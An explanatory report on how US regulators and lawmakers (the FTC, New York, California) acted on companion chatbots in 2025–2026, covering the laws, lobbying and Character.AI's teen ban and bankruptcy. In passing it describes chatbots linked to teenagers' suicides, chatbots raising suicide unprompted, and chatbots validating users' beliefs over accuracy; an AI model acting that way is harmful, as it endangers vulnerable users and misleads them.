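# How companion-chatbot companies responded to the 2025 FTC inquiry, California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law

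## What the FTC, New York and California demanded

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to sustain a human-like relationship with its user, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some companies sell almost nothing else, while others make general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that many people use as companions. Three US authorities acted on these products in 2025. New York passed a law in May. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions. California enacted SB 243 in October.

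Character.AI (corporate name Character Technologies) lets users create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Karandeep Anand was its chief executive in late 2025. Replika, which offers each user a personal companion, was founded by Eugenia Kuyda and run by Dmytro Klochko by late 2025. Nomi, a smaller rival run by its founder, Alex Cardinell, sells companions with long memories.

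The deaths of two teenagers did much to prompt the authorities to act. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, cited Setzer's death in arguing for the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador cited Raine's death when the agency issued its orders. By June 2026, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, put the number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies at 20 or more.

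### The FTC's orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission compel companies to supply information for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose, so a 6(b) order is not an accusation. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC's list did not include Replika or Nomi. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later told MLex that the agency had chosen firms "very selectively" so that the study would not drag on, but he did not explain particular omissions. As a result, the study mostly covered large companies for which companionship is one use among many. The definition in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is broad enough to include their products because it covers any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance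 by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment.

Each company had 45 days from service of the order to file a report sworn to by one of its officials. Most questions covered the period since January 2022. Much of the order concerns age, and companies had to give separate figures for age groups including children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17 and young adults from 18 to 24.

The FTC wanted each product's monthly revenue by age group and any link the company had drawn between revenue and usage. It also wanted the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes users spent chatting, and a description of every feature designed to lengthen sessions. Together, these answers would let the agency see whether the heaviest users are minors and how much the companies earn from them.

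The questions about testing cover the periods before and after launch. A company had to list every safeguard it had considered, say whether it had adopted each one, and explain why if it had not. It also had to hand over documents about concerns its own employees had raised. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had pressed for the study, explained this interest in her *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) by citing reports that staff at some companies had warned that their employers were deploying chatbots without doing enough to protect young users.

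Other questions dealt directly with minors. The FTC asked which age-assurance methods (ways of estimating or verifying a user's age) each company used, which it had rejected and why, and what happened when a user typed something that suggested they were a child. It also asked how the company decided what sexually themed conversation to allow, and how common such output was in each age group. Companies had to explain what personal data they collected and inferred from conversations, how long they kept it, who could see it, whom they shared it with or sold it to, and whether users or parents could have it deleted.

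Outsiders will not see most of the companies' answers to the FTC, because the agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The public knows only what the companies have chosen to say about their replies.

The FTC had published no findings by early December 2026. In June, Ferguson told MLex that the companies were cooperating, that data was arriving and that he expected to release the report in 2027. He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, but he wanted to finish this one sooner so that it would not describe an industry that had changed since the study began. The industry has already changed somewhat, since Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

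Ferguson does not seem eager to sue first, either. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex, adding that any later cases would rest on the FTC's existing powers against deception, unfairness and false advertising. In September 2026, CBS News reported another investigation in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It followed in October with *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Those demands concern the risks of the most advanced AI models and appear separate from the companion study.

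### New York's Article 47

The FTC asked companies about their practices, while New York imposed requirements on them through a short law that took effect on 5 November 2025 as Article 47 of the state's General Business Law. Legislators passed it as part of a much longer budget bill, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* reproduces.

New York's term is "AI companion". Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), this means a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

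- retaining information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep it going;
- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A system has to meet all three criteria, because the definition joins them with "and". The second, asking unprompted about the user's feelings, is the most demanding. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it at length, but never asks unprompted how the user is feeling, appears to fall outside the law. The definition also excludes systems that businesses use solely for customer service or internal purposes, and systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

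It is debatable whether New York's definition covers general assistants, and if so, how many. In *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the law firm Manatt interprets the definition as covering chatbots that act as companions, even if they weren't designed to. The word "designed" in the definition fits poorly with that interpretation, and the maker of a general assistant could also argue that the exclusion for research and technical tools applies.

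An operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, has two main duties. The first is to have a crisis protocol. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, bars anyone from providing an AI companion unless it contains a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

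The second duty, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), is to tell users clearly and conspicuously that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. When Article 47 took effect, it had no separate rules for minors, so adults and children got the same notice. A bill in the New York State Senate proposed to ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

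Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's law. *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani) describes the remedies as injunctions and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The law does not let injured users sue under it.

### California's SB 243

California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, covers an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition does not require that the maker intended companionship or that the chatbot asks about feelings. A general assistant with memory fits this definition more easily than New York's.

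SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance or productivity and analysis related to source information. A product that drafts business emails but also consoles its user does not qualify. The law also exempts video-game characters if they stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response.

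California, like New York, requires every operator to have a crisis protocol, but California's focuses on preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. An operator without a protocol must not let its chatbot engage with users. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites, which New York does not require.

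An operator must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. The operator must also tell all users, in the app or browser, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

An operator has heavier duties toward a user it "knows is a minor". It must tell the user that they are talking to AI. During a continuing interaction, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

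As enacted, SB 243 does not require operators to ask a user's age, estimate it or check a document, although some press reports said the law requires age verification. Its duties to minors apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, but the text does not define "knows". An operator that holds a birth date showing a user to be 15 plainly knows. It is less clear whether an operator knows when a user mentions eighth-grade homework. The standard gives operators an awkward incentive to learn less about their users, because they then owe fewer duties.

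From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. It must not include information that identifies users. The office will post the data online.

SB 243 also gives a private right of action to anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation. They can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 is a minimum, although Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) at one point describes it as a maximum fine.

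Lawyers also disagreed about the start date. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe) says that some requirements took effect immediately. The act contains no clause making them do so, so it took effect on California's usual date for new statutes, 1 January 2026, which is also the date Morrison Foerster gives. A 2026 bill, SB 300 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2026), would amend the section containing the notice and crisis duties. It was before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

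### The two laws compared

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026; reporting from 1 July 2027 |
| Covered systems | Designed to simulate a relationship, with all three listed features | Capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Notice to adults | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled |
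| Notice to known minors | Same as for adults | AI disclosure, then a break reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Detect, address and refer | Prevent harmful content, refer, and publish details |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors |
| Reports to the state | None | Annual |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured people, at least $1,000 per violation |

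Suppose a companion app meets both definitions, and a user opens it for the first time that day at 6 p.m. and chats without a break until 11.

In New York, an adult must see a notice at 6 p.m. and another by 9 p.m. If the second appears at exactly 9, the next would be due at midnight, after the session has ended. A 15-year-old gets the same two notices, with the same content, even if the operator knows their age.

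In California the adult may get no such notice. If it is clear enough from the app that no reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give only the general warning about minors. If a reasonable person would be misled, the operator must make one disclosure but need not repeat it at 9. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies may want to disclose in either case because of the risk of lawsuits.

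If the operator knows that a user is 15, California requires the AI disclosure, a reminder by 9 to take a break, and limits on sexual content throughout. If the operator doesn't know the 15-year-old's age, the teenager gets the same protections as the adult. New York therefore does more for the adult and for the teenager whose age is unknown, at least in the notices it requires, while California does more for the teenager whose age is known.

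The California and New York laws both call for operators to refer a user who mentions suicide to a crisis service. In California, operators will also include these referrals in their annual figures once reporting begins.

Lawyers disagree about which law was the first of its kind. Mitrani and Morrison Foerster name New York's, while Levi and colleagues call SB 243 the first federal or state law to address companion chatbots. New York passed its law five months before California and brought it into force eight weeks earlier. Some lawyers may have overlooked it because it took up only a few pages of a budget bill, and because Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, three weeks before New York's law took effect. Levi and colleagues also call SB 243 the first "comprehensive" state law, which is easier to defend because it added duties to minors, public reporting and private lawsuits.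 By June 2026, according to MLex, at least seven states, including California, had enacted specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors.

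## How trade groups lobbied over California's two bills

In September 2025 California lawmakers passed both SB 243 and a rival bill, AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering many companion chatbots to minors. Most of the lobbying against the two bills came from company-funded trade associations, mainly TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). They opposed AB 1064 to the end, but some of them came to accept SB 243.

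### How the bills changed

SB 243 was stricter in the spring of 2025 than it later became. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised this requirement because such rewards can lead to compulsive use. Operators would also have needed regular third-party audits. Every user, adult or child, would have seen a notice that the chatbot was not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Each year, operators would have reported to the state how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot had raised the subject itself.

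TechNet and CalChamber objected that general-purpose models did not need to keep reminding people that they were talking to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the bill on free-speech grounds. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting rewards for everyone, including adults, and thought the crisis-protocol requirement was too vague.

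AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a broader bill about children and AI. In addition to companion chatbots, the July version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) restricted AI systems that collect children's biometric data, assess their emotions or give them social scores. Bauer-Kahan agreed that month to drop the bill's limits on training AI with children's personal information. Later Senate amendments removed everything except the companion chatbot provisions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final bill barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.

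So both bills shrank, in different ways. AB 1064 ended up covering fewer products but kept its ban. SB 243 kept most of its coverage and lost many of its duties, several of them in amendments dated 4 September 2025, about a week before the final votes. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, listed its objections to those amendments in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla:

- They cut back the notices to users and, in the group's view, set a very low bar for keeping sexual content away from minors.
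- They made protections for minors depend on the operator's "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which the group said companies could easily ignore.
- They exempted a range of products, including video games and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa devices.
- They removed the third-party audits.
- They delayed reporting to the state until July 2027.

The enacted version of SB 243 also omits the limit on unpredictable rewards, which the Judiciary Committee's July analysis still listed as part of the bill, and the count of how often chatbots raised suicide themselves. That count would have measured how chatbots behaved, while the crisis referrals that operators must now report mostly measure what users say.

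Trade group lobbying probably does not explain all of these changes. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) cites two people briefed on the talks who said the recent amendments were written in consultation with Governor Gavin Newsom's office. Padilla said publicly that he was working "very collaboratively" with the office, which declined to comment on either bill.

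### Three positions

CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 243 at first, but after it was amended they preferred it to AB 1064. CCIA's Aodhan Downey called SB 243 a more "reasonable and tailored approach", and Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, called it "practical, targeted, and workable".

TechNet and the American Innovators Network maintained their objections to SB 243. TechNet granted that the bill had clearer rules than AB 1064 but still had concerns about its approach. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 invited speculative lawsuits that small companies would struggle to absorb.

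Child-safety groups, by contrast, withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote but continued to back AB 1064. The groups were Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families; the Tech Oversight Project, the parent of the California group; and the state's pediatricians. The pediatricians feared that the weakened SB 243 would make parents think their children were protected when they weren't, and that other states would copy it. Padilla replied that he too wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. He and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both.

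### How well the objections hold up

The trade groups' main complaint about AB 1064 was that it would cover nearly every chatbot. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot used the same three conditions as New York's law: memory, unprompted questions about emotions and ongoing personal dialogue. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a veto request that TechNet, CalChamber and two other groups also signed, addresses each condition in turn. It argues that most chatbots retain information and will discuss personal matters if a user brings them up, which is fair. It also argues that a bot asking whether a user needs anything could count as asking about an emotion, because a desire is an emotion. This argument is weak, especially since the definition covers only systems that also simulate a relationship.

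AB 1064's definition was also narrower than SB 243's. CCIA accepted SB 243 anyway, so breadth can't have been the whole problem. The consequences for covered products seem to have mattered more. SB 243 would require the maker of a general assistant to provide some notices and have a crisis protocol, while AB 1064 could cause it to lose its teenage users.

The phrase "not foreseeably capable" was a bigger problem because generative chatbots are unpredictable, and a company would have trouble showing that its product could not foreseeably produce a harmful reply. Bauer-Kahan said she wanted chatbots that were safe by design, but a court could have read the phrase as requiring near-perfection. Downey also objected that one of the listed harms, putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, was subjective.

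CCIA had a related worry about the knowledge standard, the rule on how sure a company must be that a user is a minor. Some children will foreseeably pose as adults, and CCIA predicted that developers would respond by withholding chatbots from California or imposing intrusive age checks. Tech Oversight had the opposite worry about SB 243, that companies would ignore their users' ages. Both worries are plausible, and the age checks that AB 1064 encouraged would also have reduced adults' privacy somewhat.

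The trade groups were less consistent on lawsuits. CCIA warned in its letter that any private right of action would encourage lawyers to stretch the law, yet SB 243 had one in April and kept it through passage. CCIA may have found this tolerable because complying with a notice requirement is easier than proving that a chatbot is incapable of harm. AB 1064's potential costs were also higher. The July version allowed punitive damages for children who suffered actual harm, and civil penalties of $25,000 per violation in cases brought by the attorney general.

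The weakest part of CCIA's letter is its estimate of what AB 1064 might cost California. In the worst case, CCIA said, the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. CCIA took forecasts that AI will raise GDP by between 1% and about 15%, and applied those percentages to California's tax revenue of roughly $266 billion. This assumes that a bill about children's companion chatbots would deprive the state of most of AI's economic benefit. A milder scenario of about $44 million a year assumes that AI companies would move 2,000 jobs out of state, but CCIA offers no evidence that they would.

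The child-safety groups had a good case for audits. Without audits, outsiders have to rely largely on what operators publish about their own protocols and, from 2027, on the figures they report. The pediatricians warned that SB 243 could become "an empty gesture" unless lawmakers restored the audits and other protections.

### What the lobbying cost

Lima-Strong compiled the spending in the table from state disclosures for the first half of 2025 and from Meta's political ad library for roughly the three months to late September. The figure for the American Innovators Network's ads covers all its California campaigns. Over two dozen of its 90-odd ads attacked AB 1064, with claims that it would "hurt classrooms", and dozens of others attacked a different Bauer-Kahan bill.

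| Group | State lobbying, first half of 2025 | Digital ads |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | About $10,000, against AB 1064 |
| CCIA | $60,000 | |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Over $50,000, several issues |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | |

On these figures, the four industry groups spent about five times as much on lobbying as the two advocacy groups. But the filings cover many bills and don't show how much was spent on SB 243 or AB 1064. They also stop at the end of June, before the busiest weeks.

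Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million. Both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, and both spent much more in the second half of the year. Bauer-Kahan claimed that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal found the claim hard to verify but thought the totals gave it some support. Bauer-Kahan also said that AB 1064 never reached the governor's desk, which is wrong, since Newsom vetoed it.

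OpenAI spent far less in its own name, just over $155,000 on state lobbying in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). But its lobbyists actively opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI also belongs to TechNet, as do Meta and Anthropic.

### Newsom signs one bill and vetoes the other

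On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He said he supported the aim of AB 1064 but that its restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. Lima-Strong noted in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) that his reasoning echoed the trade groups' argument. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

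The lobbying probably helped, but the resemblance between the trade groups' arguments and Newsom's stated objection to AB 1064 doesn't prove that they changed his mind. His objection rested on a reasonable reading of the bill's phrase "not foreseeably capable", and his office had already worked on SB 243. He may have decided which bill he wanted before either reached him.

### Whether companion companies lobbied for themselves

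Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, whose main products were at stake, appear on neither side in the April committee analysis of SB 243 or the July analysis of AB 1064, which list every organisation that registered a position. The registered opponents, which made the public case against the bills, were business and trade associations and, on SB 243, the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The three companies could still have met lawmakers privately or worked through a trade group.

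Character.AI paid for lobbying in Washington. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported $40,000 in income from the company for the second quarter of 2026, for three lobbyists who lobbied the House and Senate. The firm listed the subject as the regulation of AI technology but named no bill, so the filing doesn't show whether the money supported the federal ban on companion chatbots for minors that the company endorsed.

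### The same arguments in 2026

After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to put its proposals to California's voters. OpenAI prepared a competing ballot measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). In January the two merged their efforts into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age-assurance technology, ban advertising targeted at children, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with them.

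Other advocates distrusted an initiative that OpenAI had helped to shape. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with it, according to a joint statement from Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), two groups that had opposed it. A month later EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.

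The dispute returned to the legislature, where Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks were promoting SB 1119, which restored the independent audits dropped from SB 243. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter from April, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction and welcomed the issue's return to the legislature. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39-0, a wider margin than the 28-5 vote for SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

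OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to lobby Newsom about the bill, Gizmodo reported. Amendments a few days before the final vote narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It is unclear whether Altman had any role in those changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly that week.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also requires developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit. A year after AB 1064, California had much tougher rules for minors, and OpenAI had backed them.

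TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA were less accommodating about another Padilla bill, SB 300. SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content for known minors, while SB 300 would require operators to prevent it outright and would extend the rule beyond images. The trade groups argued that a single failure could then make a company liable, however careful it had been. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agrees in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that the bill would have this effect, but adds that if companies face that much risk, it raises significant questions about whether the products are safe for minors.

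The committee and the pediatricians who supported SB 300 also had nearly opposite understandings of what it would do to the knowledge standard. The committee read it as confirming that duties to minors require actual knowledge of a user's age, while the pediatricians believed it would cover users who, judging by the circumstances, were likely to be minors. The Senate had passed SB 300 by 38-0 before the committee took it up, and SB 1119 has since amended the same section of the law.

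The trade groups also said it was too soon to change SB 243, because nobody had yet seen how it worked. CCIA made the same argument in New York about *S 9051*, which would ban a list of chatbot features for minors. State lawmakers passed that bill unanimously in June, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). In its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), sent to Governor Kathy Hochul on 1 July, CCIA argued that the bill would add a conflicting layer of rules before anyone could measure the effect of the state's 2025 law. CCIA also asked lawmakers to protect only children under 13, and called terms such as "simulate companionship" too vague to follow.

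California's first reports were still a year away and New York's 2025 law requires none, which weakens the case for waiting for evidence. CCIA's defence of the New York law is also odd because it rests on the three-part definition that CCIA had told Newsom was too vague to administer when it appeared in AB 1064.

Hochul signed S 9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The industry seems to have won a concession, since CCIA (2026) had attacked the bill's private right of action in February but no longer mentioned one in its July letter.

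CCIA's complaint about breadth applies more strongly to New York's law than it did to AB 1064. The signed text covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not they are marketed as companions. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said that several of the twelve banned categories are broadly worded or undefined. The law also reverses SB 243's incentive on age checks, because its bans apply to any user whose age the company hasn't checked.

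By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. All twelve require crisis protocols and disclosure that the chatbot is AI. Most apply their protections for minors when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, a standard that is harder for companies to avoid than SB 243's. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires these efforts only in proportion to the risk of sexual content.

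Connecticut adopted the approach of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Its law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot can engage in any of the harmful interactions the law lists. One of these is offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

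## Character.AI: cooperation, a ban on teen chat, and bankruptcy

Character.AI's first replies to the authorities were cooperative but committed it to little. When the FTC issued its orders in September 2025, the company said it looked forward to working with the agency and pointed to safety features it had added over the previous year, including a separate version of the service for under-18s and activity reports for parents. When Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October, the company said it welcomed working with lawmakers and would comply with the law. It added that its chats already carried disclaimers telling users to treat them as fiction. These statements are weak evidence of what the company was prepared to change, because it had to answer the FTC and obey the law anyway.

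### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Open-ended chat, the company's main product, is free-form conversation between a user and a chatbot character. Until the deadline, under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company planned to lower that limit as the date approached.

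SB 243 did not require Character.AI to ban teen chat, since an operator that meets its duties to known minors can still let them chat for hours. The ban was closer to what AB 1064, the bill Newsom had vetoed, might have forced on the company. In its announcement, which Giella quotes, Character.AI correctly described its steps as "more conservative than our peers".

Teenagers kept their accounts and could still use characters to make videos and stories. In November the company introduced a guided format in which users choose characters and pick among options to steer the plot.

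To enforce the ban, Character.AI needed to identify users under 18. It said it would combine its own model, which estimates age from behaviour, with outside tools such as those from Persona, an identity-verification company. It chose to learn more about users' ages even though SB 243 gives operators a reason not to.

Chief executive Karandeep Anand said under-18s made up less than a tenth of users. State attorneys general gave similar figures a year later. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that over 2.1 million of more than 21 million US accounts are registered to minors. The real share was probably higher, because a count of registered ages leaves out children who gave a false birth date at sign-up.

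The company also promised to set up and fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit that would research safety for AI entertainment. It is unclear what became of the lab. Neither of the company's main posts about its bankruptcy, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), mentions it. If the lab still depended on Character.AI's money in October 2026, its prospects are poor.

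### Why the company said it acted

In its announcement, Character.AI attributed the ban partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats and how open-ended chat affects them. Anand told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits against the company.

The two explanations are compatible, since regulators can ask questions without suing, but they are hard to separate completely. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful-death suit over Sewell Setzer III, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the regulators' questions influenced the ban, the lawsuits did too, at least indirectly. Anand may have meant only that no court deadline or settlement talks had set the date.

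Character.AI was also under federal pressure that month. The FTC had given companies 45 days to answer its order, and senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement. The timing suggests this pressure may have influenced the decision, but a company would normally need more than a day to plan removing its main feature for a whole age group.

### Anand's views on regulation

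Around the time of the ban, Anand said publicly that he hoped it would set a higher standard for rivals, that safety rules should come from AI companies, and that Character.AI supported the GUARD Act. As introduced, the bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

The second and third positions are in some tension, because someone who wants AI companies to write the rules would not ordinarily ask Congress to ban a product for an entire age group. Anand may have wanted companies to work out what is safe and Congress to make the slower ones follow. On that reading, Character.AI had set the standard and the GUARD Act would impose it on everyone else.

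A federal ban would also have suited the company commercially. Having already given up teen chat, it would have lost fairly little, and competitors could not have picked up the teenagers it turned away. Anand could have sincerely believed in the ban and still seen this advantage. The bill carried some risk for Character.AI, since it would have required age checks for adults too, and a court might have had to decide whether guided stories with a familiar character count as companionship.

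### The critics and Kentucky's lawsuit

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, objected that the company should never have opened the product to children. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and represented Garcia, said Character.AI had not explained how its age checks would work or protect privacy. She also said it had not addressed what might happen to teenagers who were emotionally dependent on a chatbot and suddenly lost it, and that it had kept the design features that foster such dependence, which also affect adults.

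The last complaint is the most serious. The company's announcement treated open-ended chat as a risk to teenagers even when its content filters worked. If that is right, it is hard to see why the risk would end when a user turns 18. Adults' right to take risks that children may not is a reasonable argument for letting them use the product, but it doesn't settle how the company should design it. The two-hour limit partly addressed the worry about sudden loss, although teenagers had less than four weeks to adjust.

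Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, soon after the ban took effect, arguing that it did not go far enough because other features stayed open to minors. Character.AI had never hidden that they stayed open. Whether this matters depends on the extent to which a guided story can do what a chat could, and on how well the company checked ages.

Kentucky also alleged data violations that a ban on future chats could not remedy. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the state alleged that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use. The company states in its own documentation that it trains on users' interactions.

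In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits from families who accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and the court dismissed Garcia's case that October. Giella reports that the company also outlined further safety measures that year, including closer monitoring of conversations and better access to mental-health resources for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The improved access fits what SB 243 and New York's law require of a crisis protocol.

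### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or, as in this case, sells itself under court supervision. By then Colin Adams had replaced Anand as chief executive. *An Update on Character.ai* attributed the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close unless someone bid to keep it running.

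The court papers put more weight on costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that one filing attributed the company's cash shortage partly to high costs and to possible liabilities from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement". In a sworn declaration, Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

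The news site 404 Media reported the figures in Adams's declaration, and Bot Mutiny summarises them. The table's monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals ($56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff) divided by eight.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7 million |
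| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
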